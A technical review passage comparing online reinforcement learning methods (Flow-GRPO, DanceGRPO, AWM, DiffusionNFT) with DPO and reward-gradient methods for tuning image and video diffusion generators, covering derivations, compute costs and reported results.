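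A policy can learn to raise the score of a one-step guess in ways that disappear during full sampling. VaRL, from Guo and his co-authors, makes this shortcut harder to learn by repeatedly retraining its student on complete rollouts. On images, the score from full sampling kept rising for more than 10,000 updates. The retraining doesn't protect against faults in the reward model itself, since a flaw that survives full sampling would still earn a high score. Other methods guard against drift by adding ordinary training on real samples. Zhong and colleagues note that both ReFL and PRFL, a 2025 method that trains video generators with a latent reward, rely on this.

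VaRL's video run used no real samples and no penalty for diverging from the reference model, and raters still preferred the result. The raters didn't compare it with DPO or a policy-gradient method.

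## The case for online reinforcement learning on video

A policy gradient needs only a score for each clip, so it can use rewards that VADER, ReFL and DRaFT cannot. Supporters of online reinforcement learning, which trains on rollouts from the current model, also argue that these rollouts show the model's current faults, whereas stored preference pairs become outdated. They add that the rollouts need far less compute than the earlier count of 1,600 network calls per prompt suggests, because developers can skip most of those calls.

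Two teams got online reinforcement learning to work for rectified-flow models in May 2025. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned image generators in *Flow-GRPO*. The same two lead authors had released Flow-DPO four months earlier and left policy gradients for future work. Xue and colleagues applied their version, DanceGRPO, to video as well as images. Both teams first had to make the sampler random, because Euler's method is deterministic and its steps have no probabilities for training to raise or lower.

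### Adding randomness without changing the output

Simply adding noise after each Euler step doesn't work, because the latent would then be noisier than the network expects. The sampler has to remove some of the old noise to make room. As in the Flow-DPO derivation, $\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the model's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. A random step of size $h$, from noise level $t$ down to $s = t-h$, is

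$$x_s = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t) - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon.$$

The first two terms are Euler's method. The third removes some extra predicted noise, and the last adds fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. The number $\sigma_t$ sets how much noise the sampler replaces.

A simple case shows why the two additions cancel. Suppose every training video is the number 0, so $x_t$ is $t$ times the starting noise and has variance $t^2$. A perfect network then predicts $v = \hat{x}_1 = x_t/t$. For a small step, the third term lowers the variance by $\sigma_t^2 h$ and the fresh noise raises it by the same amount. The samples at each noise level therefore have the same distribution as before, although each now takes a random path.

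In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues prove the general case using the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes when samples drift and diffuse. The match is exact only for a perfect network and infinitely small steps. With 40 steps, images from the random and deterministic samplers looked the same. With 10, the random sampler's images had shifted colours and blurred details. (In their survey, Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, leave the third term out of the formula, which would leave too much noise in every sample.)

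Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$, so its probability is as easy to compute as in DDPO. Flow-GRPO uses $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$. With $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly, while too much noise ruined the images, so there was nothing to reward. DanceGRPO uses a noise level of 0.3. Tuning at higher levels sometimes produced a model that made noisy images.

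### Comparing clips within a group

GRPO generates a group of $G$ clips for one prompt, scores them, and standardises the scores:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result is the clip's advantage. For example, four clips that score 1, 2, 2 and 5 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the random steps that led to the fourth clip more likely and the steps that led to the others less likely. Adding ten points to all four scores would change nothing, so a prompt whose clips all score well doesn't count for more. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's mean.

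Let $\rho_{i,k}$ be the probability of step $k$ of clip $i$ under the current policy, divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the clip. Over $N$ steps, GRPO maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min\Big(\rho_{i,k}\,A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big).$$

Clipping limits how much the model can learn from one batch. Once the ratio for a good video exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, raising it further doesn't increase the objective, so that step's gradient becomes zero. The same happens when the ratio for a bad video falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

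DanceGRPO sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, which would be far too strict for a true probability ratio on video. The value makes sense if the code averages the log-probability over the latent. The 1% shift from the earlier example then gives a ratio of about 0.99995, which is within the allowed range.

Flow-GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty at each step. The policy and the reference model use Gaussians with the same variance, so the penalty is proportional to $\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, the squared difference between their velocities.

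### Flow-GRPO on images

Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 images per group. Training on GenEval's checks for objects, colours and positions raised the model's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. Training with a text-accuracy reward raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Neither reward has a useful gradient. The model also generalised beyond its training examples. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%.

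The team also compared Flow-GRPO with DPO, using groups of the same size. DPO trained on the best and worst image in each group. Offline DPO used only images from the original model, while online DPO switched to a newer copy of the model every 40 steps. Online DPO did better than offline DPO, which supports the argument for fresh samples, and Flow-GRPO did better than both. But Flow-GRPO also used fresher samples than online DPO and learned from all 24 images in a group instead of two, so its lead over online DPO doesn't show that the DPO loss itself is worse.

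The KL penalty preserved image quality or diversity, depending on the reward. Without it, the model still reached 95% on GenEval, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, that score was 4.01. When the reward was PickScore, removing the penalty didn't lower quality, but different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. The penalty slowed training, and some prompts still led to reward hacking.

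### DanceGRPO on HunyuanVideo

Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests. But their examples show the tuned model making similar images from different starting noise.

For the text-to-video experiment, they trained HunyuanVideo on 64 H800 GPUs with 480 × 480 pixel clips. Each experiment used more than 10,000 prompts, about a hundred times the number at which they said DDPO and DPOK became unstable.

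Choosing a reward was harder. VideoScore gave scores that were too unstable, and VisionReward's separate scores were often inaccurate. The team settled on VideoAlign but dropped its text-alignment score, which was also unstable, and trained only on its scores for visual quality and motion quality. They also had VideoAlign sample more frames per second to make training steadier.

The VideoAlign score for visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03, and the score for motion rose from 1.37 to 3.85. The paper reports these as gains of 56% and 181%, but the percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding ten points to every motion score would leave all the comparisons the same but reduce the 181% to 22%. VideoAlign also supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores, as it did in the Flow-DPO experiments.

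Human artists also compared the tuned and untuned models on 200 prompts and generally preferred the tuned one. This is better evidence that the videos improved, but the comparison didn't include a DPO-tuned model. In an image-to-video experiment with another model, SkyReels-I2V, the team trained only on motion because the supplied first frame largely determines how the clip looks. Artists preferred the tuned model there too.

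Video training worked only when all clips for a prompt started from the same noise. With different starting noise, training became unstable and the model exploited the reward. This is probably because starting noise strongly affects a clip's quality, but the policy can't change it. If a clip scores well because of its starting noise, GRPO still reinforces all its later random steps. Sharing the starting noise removes this source of variation, much as DenseDPO's matched pairs remove differences in motion.

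### The comparison with DPO, DDPO and ReFL

The direct comparison between methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022. The team trained it separately on HPSv2.1 and on CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| Online DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
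| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DanceGRPO came first, but ReFL came close on both scores, so the table is much stronger evidence against DPO than for policy gradients over reward gradients. But the DPO result is suspiciously poor. Online DPO barely improved the model here, whereas it came second in the Flow-GRPO experiments, and the released Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the untuned model in more than 70% of comparisons scored by PickScore. A better choice of $\beta$ or learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

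A high training score also didn't guarantee a better model. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone, that score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and its images looked oily. When they added CLIP score as a second reward, HPSv2.1 rose only to 0.343, but GenEval rose to 0.687. They standardised each reward within the group before adding them so that a reward with a wider range wouldn't dominate.

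DanceGRPO also learned from a reward with no useful gradient, which was 1 for images above a threshold and 0 for all others.

### Fewer steps to sample and train

The simplest way to reduce compute is to generate lower-quality samples during training. Liu and colleagues used 10 sampling steps during Flow-GRPO training and 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images were visibly flawed, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better. Reducing the number of steps to five didn't consistently help.

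The policy also doesn't have to train on every step it samples. If a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, sampling a 25-step clip takes the compute of 25 forward passes, and training on all its steps takes another 75. DanceGRPO trains on a random 60% of steps, which lowers the total from 100 to 70. In tests on an image version of HunyuanVideo, the first 30% of steps, starting from pure noise, contributed most. But training only on those steps did worse than training on all of them, probably because the model wasn't trained on the later refinements.

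Training on a single step would lower the total to 28. The other 24 steps can then use Euler's method, because only steps used to train the policy need a probability. MixGRPO introduced this kind of mixed sampling for a subset of steps.

LongCat-Video, an open 13-billion-parameter generator from the Chinese company Meituan, takes this approach to its limit. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), the clips in a group share their starting noise and differ only in the noise added at one randomly chosen early step, so any difference in their scores must come from that step. This solves DDPO's problem of rewarding all the steps in a path equally.

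With one random step, the gradient has a simple form. For a noise schedule with $a = 1$, it is

$$-\frac{3}{2}\,A_i\,\sqrt{\frac{h(1-t)}{t}}\;\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta.$$

The product $A_i\,\epsilon$ is a rough estimate of how the reward changes with the velocity. If adding $\epsilon$ improved the clip, the update trains the network to move the latent in that direction by itself. One clip gives a very poor estimate for a latent with millions of numbers, so training has to average over many clips.

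The square root also gives the weakest updates to the steps that determine layout and large movements, because for steps of equal size it is nine times smaller at $t = 0.9$ than at $t = 0.1$. The $\beta_t$ version of Flow-DPO had a similar imbalance. LongCat-Video's developers divide the loss by the square root to correct this, and *AV-GRPO* (2026), a paper on generating sound and video together, does the same.

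Mixed sampling can also fail. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* that MixGRPO's reward tended to collapse on video when few steps were random. They switched to one random step per prompt, with different steps for different prompts, and corrected for the same imbalance between noise levels. LongCat-Video also chooses the step separately for each prompt. Spreading the random steps over a range of noise levels in each batch may keep training stable.

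(The framework's printed formula applies the correction before clipping. Wherever the correction enlarges the ratio, this would remove the gradient for good clips and keep it for bad ones. The correction presumably belongs outside the clipping.)

### Sharing the start of a rollout

Clips in a group can also share their first steps and branch later. Sixteen separate 50-step clips take 800 network calls without guidance. If they share the first 10 steps, the total is $10 + 16 \times 40 = 650$. Sharing the first 40 reduces it to 200, but by then the layout is fixed, so the clips differ only in details and the model can learn only about those.

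TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO split the path several times. This also helps assign credit, since any difference between clips that were identical up to a certain step must come from later steps. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues report that TreeGRPO made training 2.4 times faster at the same quality. BranchGRPO took 55% less time than DanceGRPO and improved alignment by 16%, and a version that branches only at critical steps ran 4.7 times faster.

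*OP-GRPO* (2026) instead reuses samples from older policies and uses probability ratios to correct for the difference between those policies and the current one. This requires fewer rollouts but gives up some of the supposed advantage over DPO, which is training on fresh samples from the current policy. The ratios are also difficult to use on large latents.

### Training on finished clips

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) and DiffusionNFT, both from September 2025, don't need the sampling path. Like Diffusion-DPO, they add fresh noise to finished samples and train on the velocity error. They can therefore use any sampler, including a deterministic one, and need to store only the finished latents and their scores.

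Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, multiply each sample's ordinary pretraining loss by its advantage. When every batch is fresh, the gradient is that of

$$A_i\,\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2,$$

plus a penalty on the squared difference between the policy's and the reference model's velocities. The update makes the model better at denoising good samples and worse at denoising bad ones.

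They argue that this is a less noisy version of what DDPO does. DDPO trains the network to predict the next, slightly cleaner state, while AWM uses the finished sample as its target. The two targets point in the same direction on average, but the next state contains fresh random noise unrelated to the final result. By their formula, at $t = 0.5$ with 25 equal steps, this noise adds 10.6 to the variance of each number in the training target, a variance that would otherwise average at most 4. Halving the step size raises the added variance to 23.

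In the AWM experiments, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's PickScore in 28 GPU-hours instead of 956 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and in 50 instead of 339 on FLUX. AWM also sampled without guidance, which halves the network calls, so lower variance may explain only part of the gap.

DiffusionNFT, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, converts each score into a number $r$ between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), with 0.5 for an average sample. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity predicted by the model that made the samples. The loss is

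$$r\,\|v-v^+\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v-v^-\|^2,\qquad v^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}).$$

The policy learns to move from the old prediction towards the velocity of a good sample and away from that of a bad one. For a bad sample, it is trained so that an equal move in the opposite direction would lead to the sample's velocity. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger move.

On GenEval, DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24, its score without guidance, to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95 and used guidance. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. Training on only the good samples, without the bad ones, made the model collapse.

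The AWM and DiffusionNFT experiments were on images. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict the average velocity over a longer step. *SHIFT* uses an approach close to AWM's for video.

### How close this comes to DPO

If a group contains only two clips, standardising their scores within the group gives them advantages of +1 and −1, however large the gap between the scores. AWM's gradient, leaving out its penalty, is then the gradient of the winner's velocity error minus the gradient of the loser's. This is the same direction as the Flow-DPO update.

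The two methods still weight pairs differently. AWM divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so pairs with a larger score gap count for more. It also lacks the sigmoid that reduces a pair's weight in DPO. Omitting it would be dangerous on a fixed set of pairs, but AWM uses each batch for only one update. Once the policy stops making a certain kind of bad clip, such clips disappear from the training data.

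DiffusionNFT differs from DPO in another way. Let $d = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ be the change in the policy's prediction, and let $b = v - v_{\text{old}}$ be the old model's error. Expanding the DiffusionNFT loss gives

$$\|b\|^2-2\beta\,(2r-1)\,d\cdot b+\beta^2\|d\|^2.$$

In Flow-DPO, the change in a clip's error is $\|d\|^2 - 2\,d\cdot b$ if the old model is also the reference model. Flow-DPO subtracts the loser's change from the winner's. When training begins, $d$ is zero, and the Flow-DPO and DiffusionNFT losses push the policy in the same direction on a pair with $r = 1$ for the winner and $r = 0$ for the loser. Later, Flow-DPO can keep lowering its loss by moving the policy further from the loser, because the loser's $\|d\|^2$ is subtracted. DiffusionNFT always adds this term, so moving too far raises the loss.

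In the earlier one-number example, the true velocity was −3 and the network predicted −2.6. If that clip is bad and $\beta = 1$, DiffusionNFT's loss is lowest at a prediction of −2.2, which is as far above −2.6 as the true velocity is below it. DPO's loss has no such minimum to stop the prediction from moving further away.

A developer could therefore move from DPO to online reinforcement learning mostly by changing the data. The model would train on groups of newly generated videos instead of stored pairs, and a reward model or a program would supply the labels.

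### Use in complete video systems

LongCat-Video applied GRPO after supervised fine-tuning and trained only a LoRA. Each of the 500 updates used 64 prompts, with four clips per prompt and 16 sampling steps per clip. This took 64 network calls per prompt, or 128 with guidance, instead of 1,600. The run generated 128,000 clips, slightly more than the 108,000 in the Flow-DPO dataset. Online training on a large video model can therefore require about as many videos as building a large preference dataset, though the videos from online training are harder to reuse for the next model.

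The team used several rewards to limit reward hacking. HPSv3 favoured static videos when used alone, so they added a motion reward, a version of VideoAlign retrained on their own annotations. They gave it greyscale videos so that it couldn't favour particular colours. They also retrained VideoAlign's text-alignment score, which DanceGRPO had dropped, and kept it as a reward.

LongCat-Video also changes how GRPO standardises scores. GRPO normally divides by each group's own standard deviation, so four clips that score 2.501, 2.502, 2.502 and 2.505 get the same advantages as the clips in the earlier example, which scored 1, 2, 2 and 5, even though the tiny differences may be only errors of the reward model. LongCat-Video divides by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. If that is 1.5, the advantages of the four nearly equal clips shrink by a factor of 1,000.

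Human raters preferred LongCat-Video to Wan2.2, the leading open model at the time. It was nearly level with the commercial PixVerse-V5, with 242 wins to 246 losses, and Google's Veo 3 did better. These results reflect pretraining and fine-tuning as well as GRPO, so they don't show how much GRPO contributed. The developers used GRPO only on text-to-video, but report that the improvements carried over to animating images and extending videos.

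The April 2026 framework from Xue, who also led DanceGRPO, and colleagues follows a similar order, with supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. The fine-tuning removes the most serious failures, which gives reinforcement learning a more stable starting point. GRPO improved the overall result in human comparisons by 31%, mostly through better visual quality and motion. Text alignment improved less, which the team attributes to an inaccurate reward model. The team also used GRPO to train a language model that rewrites users' prompts, which added another 20%.

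Developers had become more interested in GRPO by 2026. The survey by Liu and colleagues counts more than 200 papers on GRPO for generators since mid-2025. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) uses a weighted sum of all three VideoAlign scores as its reward. DPO remained in use, and *TeleBoost* describes it as a way to unlearn static frames. The LongCat-Video and April 2026 teams didn't report choosing GRPO because it had beaten DPO on their own models.

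### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether a video is right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained a five-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 to generate videos of a ball moving through a maze. Software tracks the ball and compares its path with the correct one. The reward is

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{exact}}+0.5\,R_{\text{precision}}+0.2\,R_{\text{fidelity}},$$

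where $R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 only for a perfect path, $R_{\text{precision}}$ is the share of steps completed before the first mistake, and $R_{\text{fidelity}}$ measures whether the maze stays unchanged. If the ball takes four correct steps out of ten and the walls don't move, the reward is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can solve a whole maze.

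With the tracked path as the reward, the generator made large gains on most tasks. When a vision-language model judged the videos instead, the generator learned to make convincing videos that didn't solve the maze. The table shows how often the generator's path matched the correct one exactly.

| Task | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% |
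| Avoiding traps | 38.9% | 90.3% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 4.2% | 30.6% |

Performance on irregular mazes fell by nine points, although the paper's text describes consistent improvement on all five tasks. Fine-tuning on example solutions first was important because the original model had an exact-match rate of zero on every task, so its rollouts would have contained few, if any, complete solutions to reinforce.

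The team also trained the model to generate videos of a robot moving towards a target. For this task, the reward was based on how similar the generated frames were to those of a real recording, as measured by a frozen vision network. Training with this reward roughly halved the errors in the robot's path.

The same maze tracker could have been used to pick the winning and losing videos for DPO, but the experiments compare GRPO only with supervised fine-tuning and other existing models.

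## Where the positions part: cost, quality and reward hacking

The maze experiments left out DPO, so they can't show whether a developer should choose GRPO over DPO. That choice depends on three disputed points: how much compute is needed for rollouts and reward gradients, whether online training beats DPO at equal compute, and whether DPO avoids reward hacking. The most detailed evidence on compute comes from *FewStepRL*, by Lin and colleagues.

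### Rollouts from a four-step generator

Lin and colleagues reduced the compute for rollouts by tuning a distilled version of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, which makes a clip in four network calls instead of 100. They used the same code to run seven tuning methods for 250 iterations each. The five methods that need only scores generated 2,048 full-size clips per iteration, 16 for each of 128 prompts, on 32 H20 GPUs.

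Each of these five runs took between 1,631 and 1,824 GPU-hours, or a little over two days of elapsed time. Each generated 512,000 clips, more than 700 hours of footage, and used about 12 GPU-seconds per clip, including training. In the fastest run, generating and scoring the clips took about 291 of the 734 seconds in an iteration, less than the updates that followed.

If network calls accounted for all of the 291 seconds, an ordinary sampler with 100 calls per clip instead of four would take more than two hours per iteration and about 17,000 GPU-hours for the whole run. These are upper estimates, because decoding and scoring take part of the 291 seconds and wouldn't grow with the number of calls.

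Developers have to distil the generator first, but this may not take long. *HorizonFlow* distilled the two-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict2.5 in 600 iterations, using 9,216 captions, 72 clips from the original model and no real video. The four-step model scored higher than the 35-step original. Developers who want fast generation for their users will often distil a model anyway.

Few-step generators do make the training itself harder. They predict the average velocity over a long stretch of the path, whereas Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT are designed for models that predict the velocity at a single noise level. If a sample's velocity changes steadily from −4 to −2 along a stretch, the average of −3 is right for one large step but wrong at both ends. Lin and colleagues therefore recover the single-level velocity, either from how the network's prediction changes along the path or from an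 auxiliary network. In their image experiments, unmodified DiffusionNFT lowered the training reward from 1.450 to 1.440, while the adapted version raised it to 1.509.

*DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), a report on an interactive video generator, adds that strong reward updates can make a few-step model highly unstable, so its developers let the model change only gradually.

The gains may also be limited to few-step sampling. When Lin and colleagues sampled their tuned image models with 32 steps instead of four, the average HPSv3 score rose by 1% for one model and fell by 3% to 13% for the others. Some images looked cleaner with eight or sixteen steps, but a developer who wants the best 50-step generator can't assume that tuning its four-step version will produce one.

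The table gives the video results. The text alignment column is VideoAlign's score, which was part of the training reward. The last column shows movement as measured by VBench, which no method trained on. OPSD uses the reward gradient to construct a better and a worse version of each clip, then trains the model towards the better one and away from the worse one.

| Method | GPU-hours | Training reward | Text alignment | VBench total | Movement |
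|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 16.54 | 1.85 | 83.68 | – |
| GRPO | 1,633 | 15.89 | 1.23 | 83.62 | 59.62 |
| AWM | 1,637 | 16.66 | 1.84 | 83.70 | 58.89 |
| AWM, auxiliary network | 1,824 | 16.78 | 1.82 | 83.64 | 58.61 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,631 | 16.80 | 1.80 | 83.62 | 58.06 |
| DiffusionNFT, auxiliary network | 1,824 | 17.93 | 1.68 | 83.38 | 53.33 |
| OPSD (reward gradient) | 2,623 | 16.26 | 1.91 | 83.60 | 59.44 |
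| ReFL (reward gradient) | 2,426 | 16.46 | 1.89 | 83.69 | 59.17 |

The amount of compute was manageable, but the videos improved little by any measure outside the training reward. DiffusionNFT with an auxiliary network raised that reward the most, from 16.54 to 17.93, but had the lowest VBench total. AWM had the highest VBench total, only 0.02 points above the untuned model. Each method had a single run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

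GRPO, the method that made online training popular for video, ended below its starting reward. It was the only one of the seven methods that needed a random sampler during training, and all seven used a deterministic one for evaluation. With only four large sampling steps, the noisy training clips may have differed too much from the evaluation clips, which could explain the drop. A different noise level or learning rate might have helped.

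### Why reward gradients fell behind on video

On images, the same two reward-gradient methods, ReFL and OPSD, had been the best and the fastest. ReFL finished 400 iterations in 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 47 hours for GRPO. ReFL raised the training reward from 1.45 to 1.62 and OPSD raised it to 1.64, while none of the score-only methods got above 1.52. ReFL and OPSD also led on GenEval2, which tests whether images contain what the prompt describes.

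On video, the two methods needed 48 GPUs because of the gradient's memory use. Each GPU handled the same number of clips as before, so the two methods trained on 1.5 times as many clips as the others, but their reward still ended slightly below where it started.

One difference is that VideoAlign's motion and text scores provided no gradient. These scores accounted for about two-thirds of the lost reward in the GRPO run, although they make up only about 4% of the total reward in Lin and colleagues' calculation. The 4% figure understates their influence because the code rescales both scores to centre them near zero before adding them, so they contribute little to the total even when they vary a lot between clips.

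The missing gradients don't explain why the reward-gradient methods underperformed. ReFL had gradients for both of its HPSv3 scores, yet those scores fell by 0.03 and 0.05, which accounts for its entire loss of reward. Text alignment, for which it had no gradient, rose slightly.

The way the clips were decoded is a more likely cause. Wan's decoder is causal, so it uses earlier frames to reconstruct later ones. Lin and colleagues decoded one latent frame at a time, which made the decoder treat every frame as the first of a clip. The resulting gradient differed by 79 degrees from the one they got by decoding two frames together. A small step 79 degrees off gives about 19% of the improvement of an equal step in the right direction. For the second frame alone, the two gradients were nearly at right angles, so a step would have given almost no improvement.

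Numerical precision can cause a similar error. Running HPSv3 in the lower-precision format of its released weights turned the gradient by 76 degrees on average but changed the score by only about 0.003, so a developer who checked only the scores wouldn't notice the problem. Lin and colleagues avoided this by using higher precision.

Decoding two frames together would have taken 126 GB, too much for a 144 GB GPU that already had 26 GB in use. Moving intermediate results off the GPU would have made it fit, at about 189 seconds per iteration, or 630 GPU-hours over the full run. That is about a quarter of what ReFL used. Rerunning ReFL this way would test whether the decoding shortcut was to blame, although two frames may still be too few.

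Other results, including VaRL's, suggest that reward gradients can work on video. In a compute comparison by Wang and colleagues, Flow-GRPO took 167 A100 GPU-hours, and Diffusion-DRF took slightly less and scored higher. That experiment used shorter and smaller clips, so computing the gradient took much less memory.

### Budgets in other experiments

Training on every denoising step of an ordinary sampler is still difficult because it takes so much compute. *Flash-GRPO* (2026) compares a version of GRPO that trains on one step per clip with the full Flow-GRPO, but only for the first half of the training schedule, because the full method took too much compute. At the halfway point, the one-step version had reached a reward of about 5.4, against 5.1 for the full one. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on one step per video, while its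 GRPO baselines train on two, and it generates a quarter as many videos per update as they do.

Training on shorter, lower-resolution clips also saves compute. *Seeing What Matters* (2025) tuned the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 on 32 H100 GPUs with clips of 53 frames at 240 × 416 pixels. With Wan's compression, such a clip has 5,460 tokens, a sixth as many as the five-second clip at 480 × 832, so attention compares 1/36 as many pairs of tokens. But this training can't directly correct faults that appear only at full length or resolution, such as a face that changes after four seconds.

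Choosing DPO doesn't guarantee low compute use either. The five-stage preference-training pipeline in *Diffusion-APO* took about 64,000 GPU-hours on H200s, roughly 40 times as much as Lin and colleagues' fastest run. The models and GPUs differ and the pipeline includes online stages, so this isn't a comparison of the two losses. *TeleBoost* reports that DPO has high peak memory use because it backpropagates through the winner and the loser together, whereas GRPO wastes computing time because GPUs sit idle between generating, scoring and training.

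In October 2026, the survey by Li and colleagues still described reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as relatively uncommon for video. A month later, Lin and colleagues called reinforcement learning standard for diffusion models. These descriptions could both be true, because diffusion models include image generators. Li and colleagues write that stable, detailed rewards are difficult to design for long videos, and that DPO is attractive where good reward models are hard to train. They don't present compute as the main obstacle.

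GPU-hours alone can't show which method is more efficient, because the runs end at different levels of quality. A better measure would be the compute each method needs to reach the same human preference rate over the same pretrained model. That total would have to include distillation, training the reward model and generating any stored pairs.

### DPO against online training at equal compute

FewStepRL includes no DPO run. Wang and colleagues trained Wan2.1 with both Flow-DPO and Flow-GRPO, but left Flow-DPO out of their cost table because it uses existing pairs and generates no videos during training. Their benchmark results don't settle the comparison either, since both tuned models scored below the untuned one. Flow-DPO also learned from human-annotated pairs while Flow-GRPO learned from a reward model, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the algorithm.

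A comparison that leaves out generating the stored pairs omits a lot of DPO's computation. By the earlier estimate, the clips in the Flow-DPO dataset would take about 10.8 million network calls, while the 512,000 clips in one of Lin and colleagues' runs took about two million. Other developers can reuse the DPO pairs, which spreads those calls over several models. But for a developer who has to create a new dataset, rollouts from a four-step generator could take less compute than offline DPO.

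Few-step generators also make online DPO more practical. With four steps and no guidance, a DPO update on a newly generated pair takes 12 forward passes instead of 204. That is three times as many as an update on a stored pair takes, down from 51 times, so there is much less reason to keep using old pairs.

*Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) chose GRPO over DPO to improve the appearance of people in generated videos. Its reasons were that GRPO trains on the current model's output, uses the size of the scores, not just their order, and can combine several goals. Online DPO also trains on the current model's output, and it can combine goals if a developer adds several scores before choosing the winner of each pair. Only the use of score size is particular to GRPO, and a DPO loss that weights pairs by their score difference would recover part of that advantage.

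*AgenticGen* (2026) compares DPO and GRPO using rendered videos, but the model it trains writes drafts for video advertisements and doesn't generate the videos. One reward predicts how well an advertisement will perform, and another checks it against a set of quality criteria. The win rates below are against the model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Training | Predicted performance | Quality criteria | Average |
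|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.2% | 49.5% | 51.8% |
| GRPO, performance reward | 61.0% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, quality reward | 50.8% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| GRPO, both rewards | 60.5% | 55.9% | 58.2% |

The GRPO models did best on whichever reward they had trained on, and the evaluation used that same reward. This supports using several rewards, but it isn't a fair test against DPO and provides little evidence about tuning a video generator.

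DPO has done well against other offline methods on video. *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (2025) tested it on pairs ranked by a geometric measure. On VideoReward's overall score, the DPO model beat the untuned model in 73% of comparisons, while models trained by fine-tuning on the winners or by reward-weighted regression each beat it in about 64%. This agrees with the Flow-DPO experiments, but neither study included a policy-gradient run.

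The Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO experiments are the closest tests of online DPO against GRPO, but they used images, and their results differ on how well DPO works. Neither shows how the methods would compare on video with the same number of network calls.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) counts the compute for both generation and training when it compares DDPO with a method that generates many images, keeps the best and fine-tunes on them. It treats a backward pass as two forward passes. In one setup, the method generated 100 images for each of 1,600 prompts with 40 steps per image, which took 6.4 million forward passes. Fine-tuning on the best ten images per prompt for ten epochs added the equivalent of 480,000. A comparison that counted only the fine-tuning would have missed 93% of the compute.

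A similar test for video would start from one generator and one set of prompts, and give every method the same total number of passes. Online DPO and GRPO would use the same scorer and number of rollouts. Offline DPO would use some of its passes to create pairs and the rest to train on them repeatedly. Each method would also get the same number of trial runs to choose settings, since a badly chosen $\beta$ could decide the result.

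Human labels need to be counted separately from compute, because there is no fixed rate for converting the ten days of annotation in Du and colleagues' experiment into GPU-hours. A fair comparison could give both methods the same labels. DPO would train on them directly, while the online method would first use them to train a reward model and then use more compute to generate rollouts. This would test whether training a reward model on the labels improves the results enough to justify the extra compute.

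### Reward hacking from stored pairs

DPO is still exposed to reward hacking if a reward model was used to choose the winning videos, because that model's errors are already in the training data. This is true even though DPO doesn't use a reward model to score the policy's new videos.

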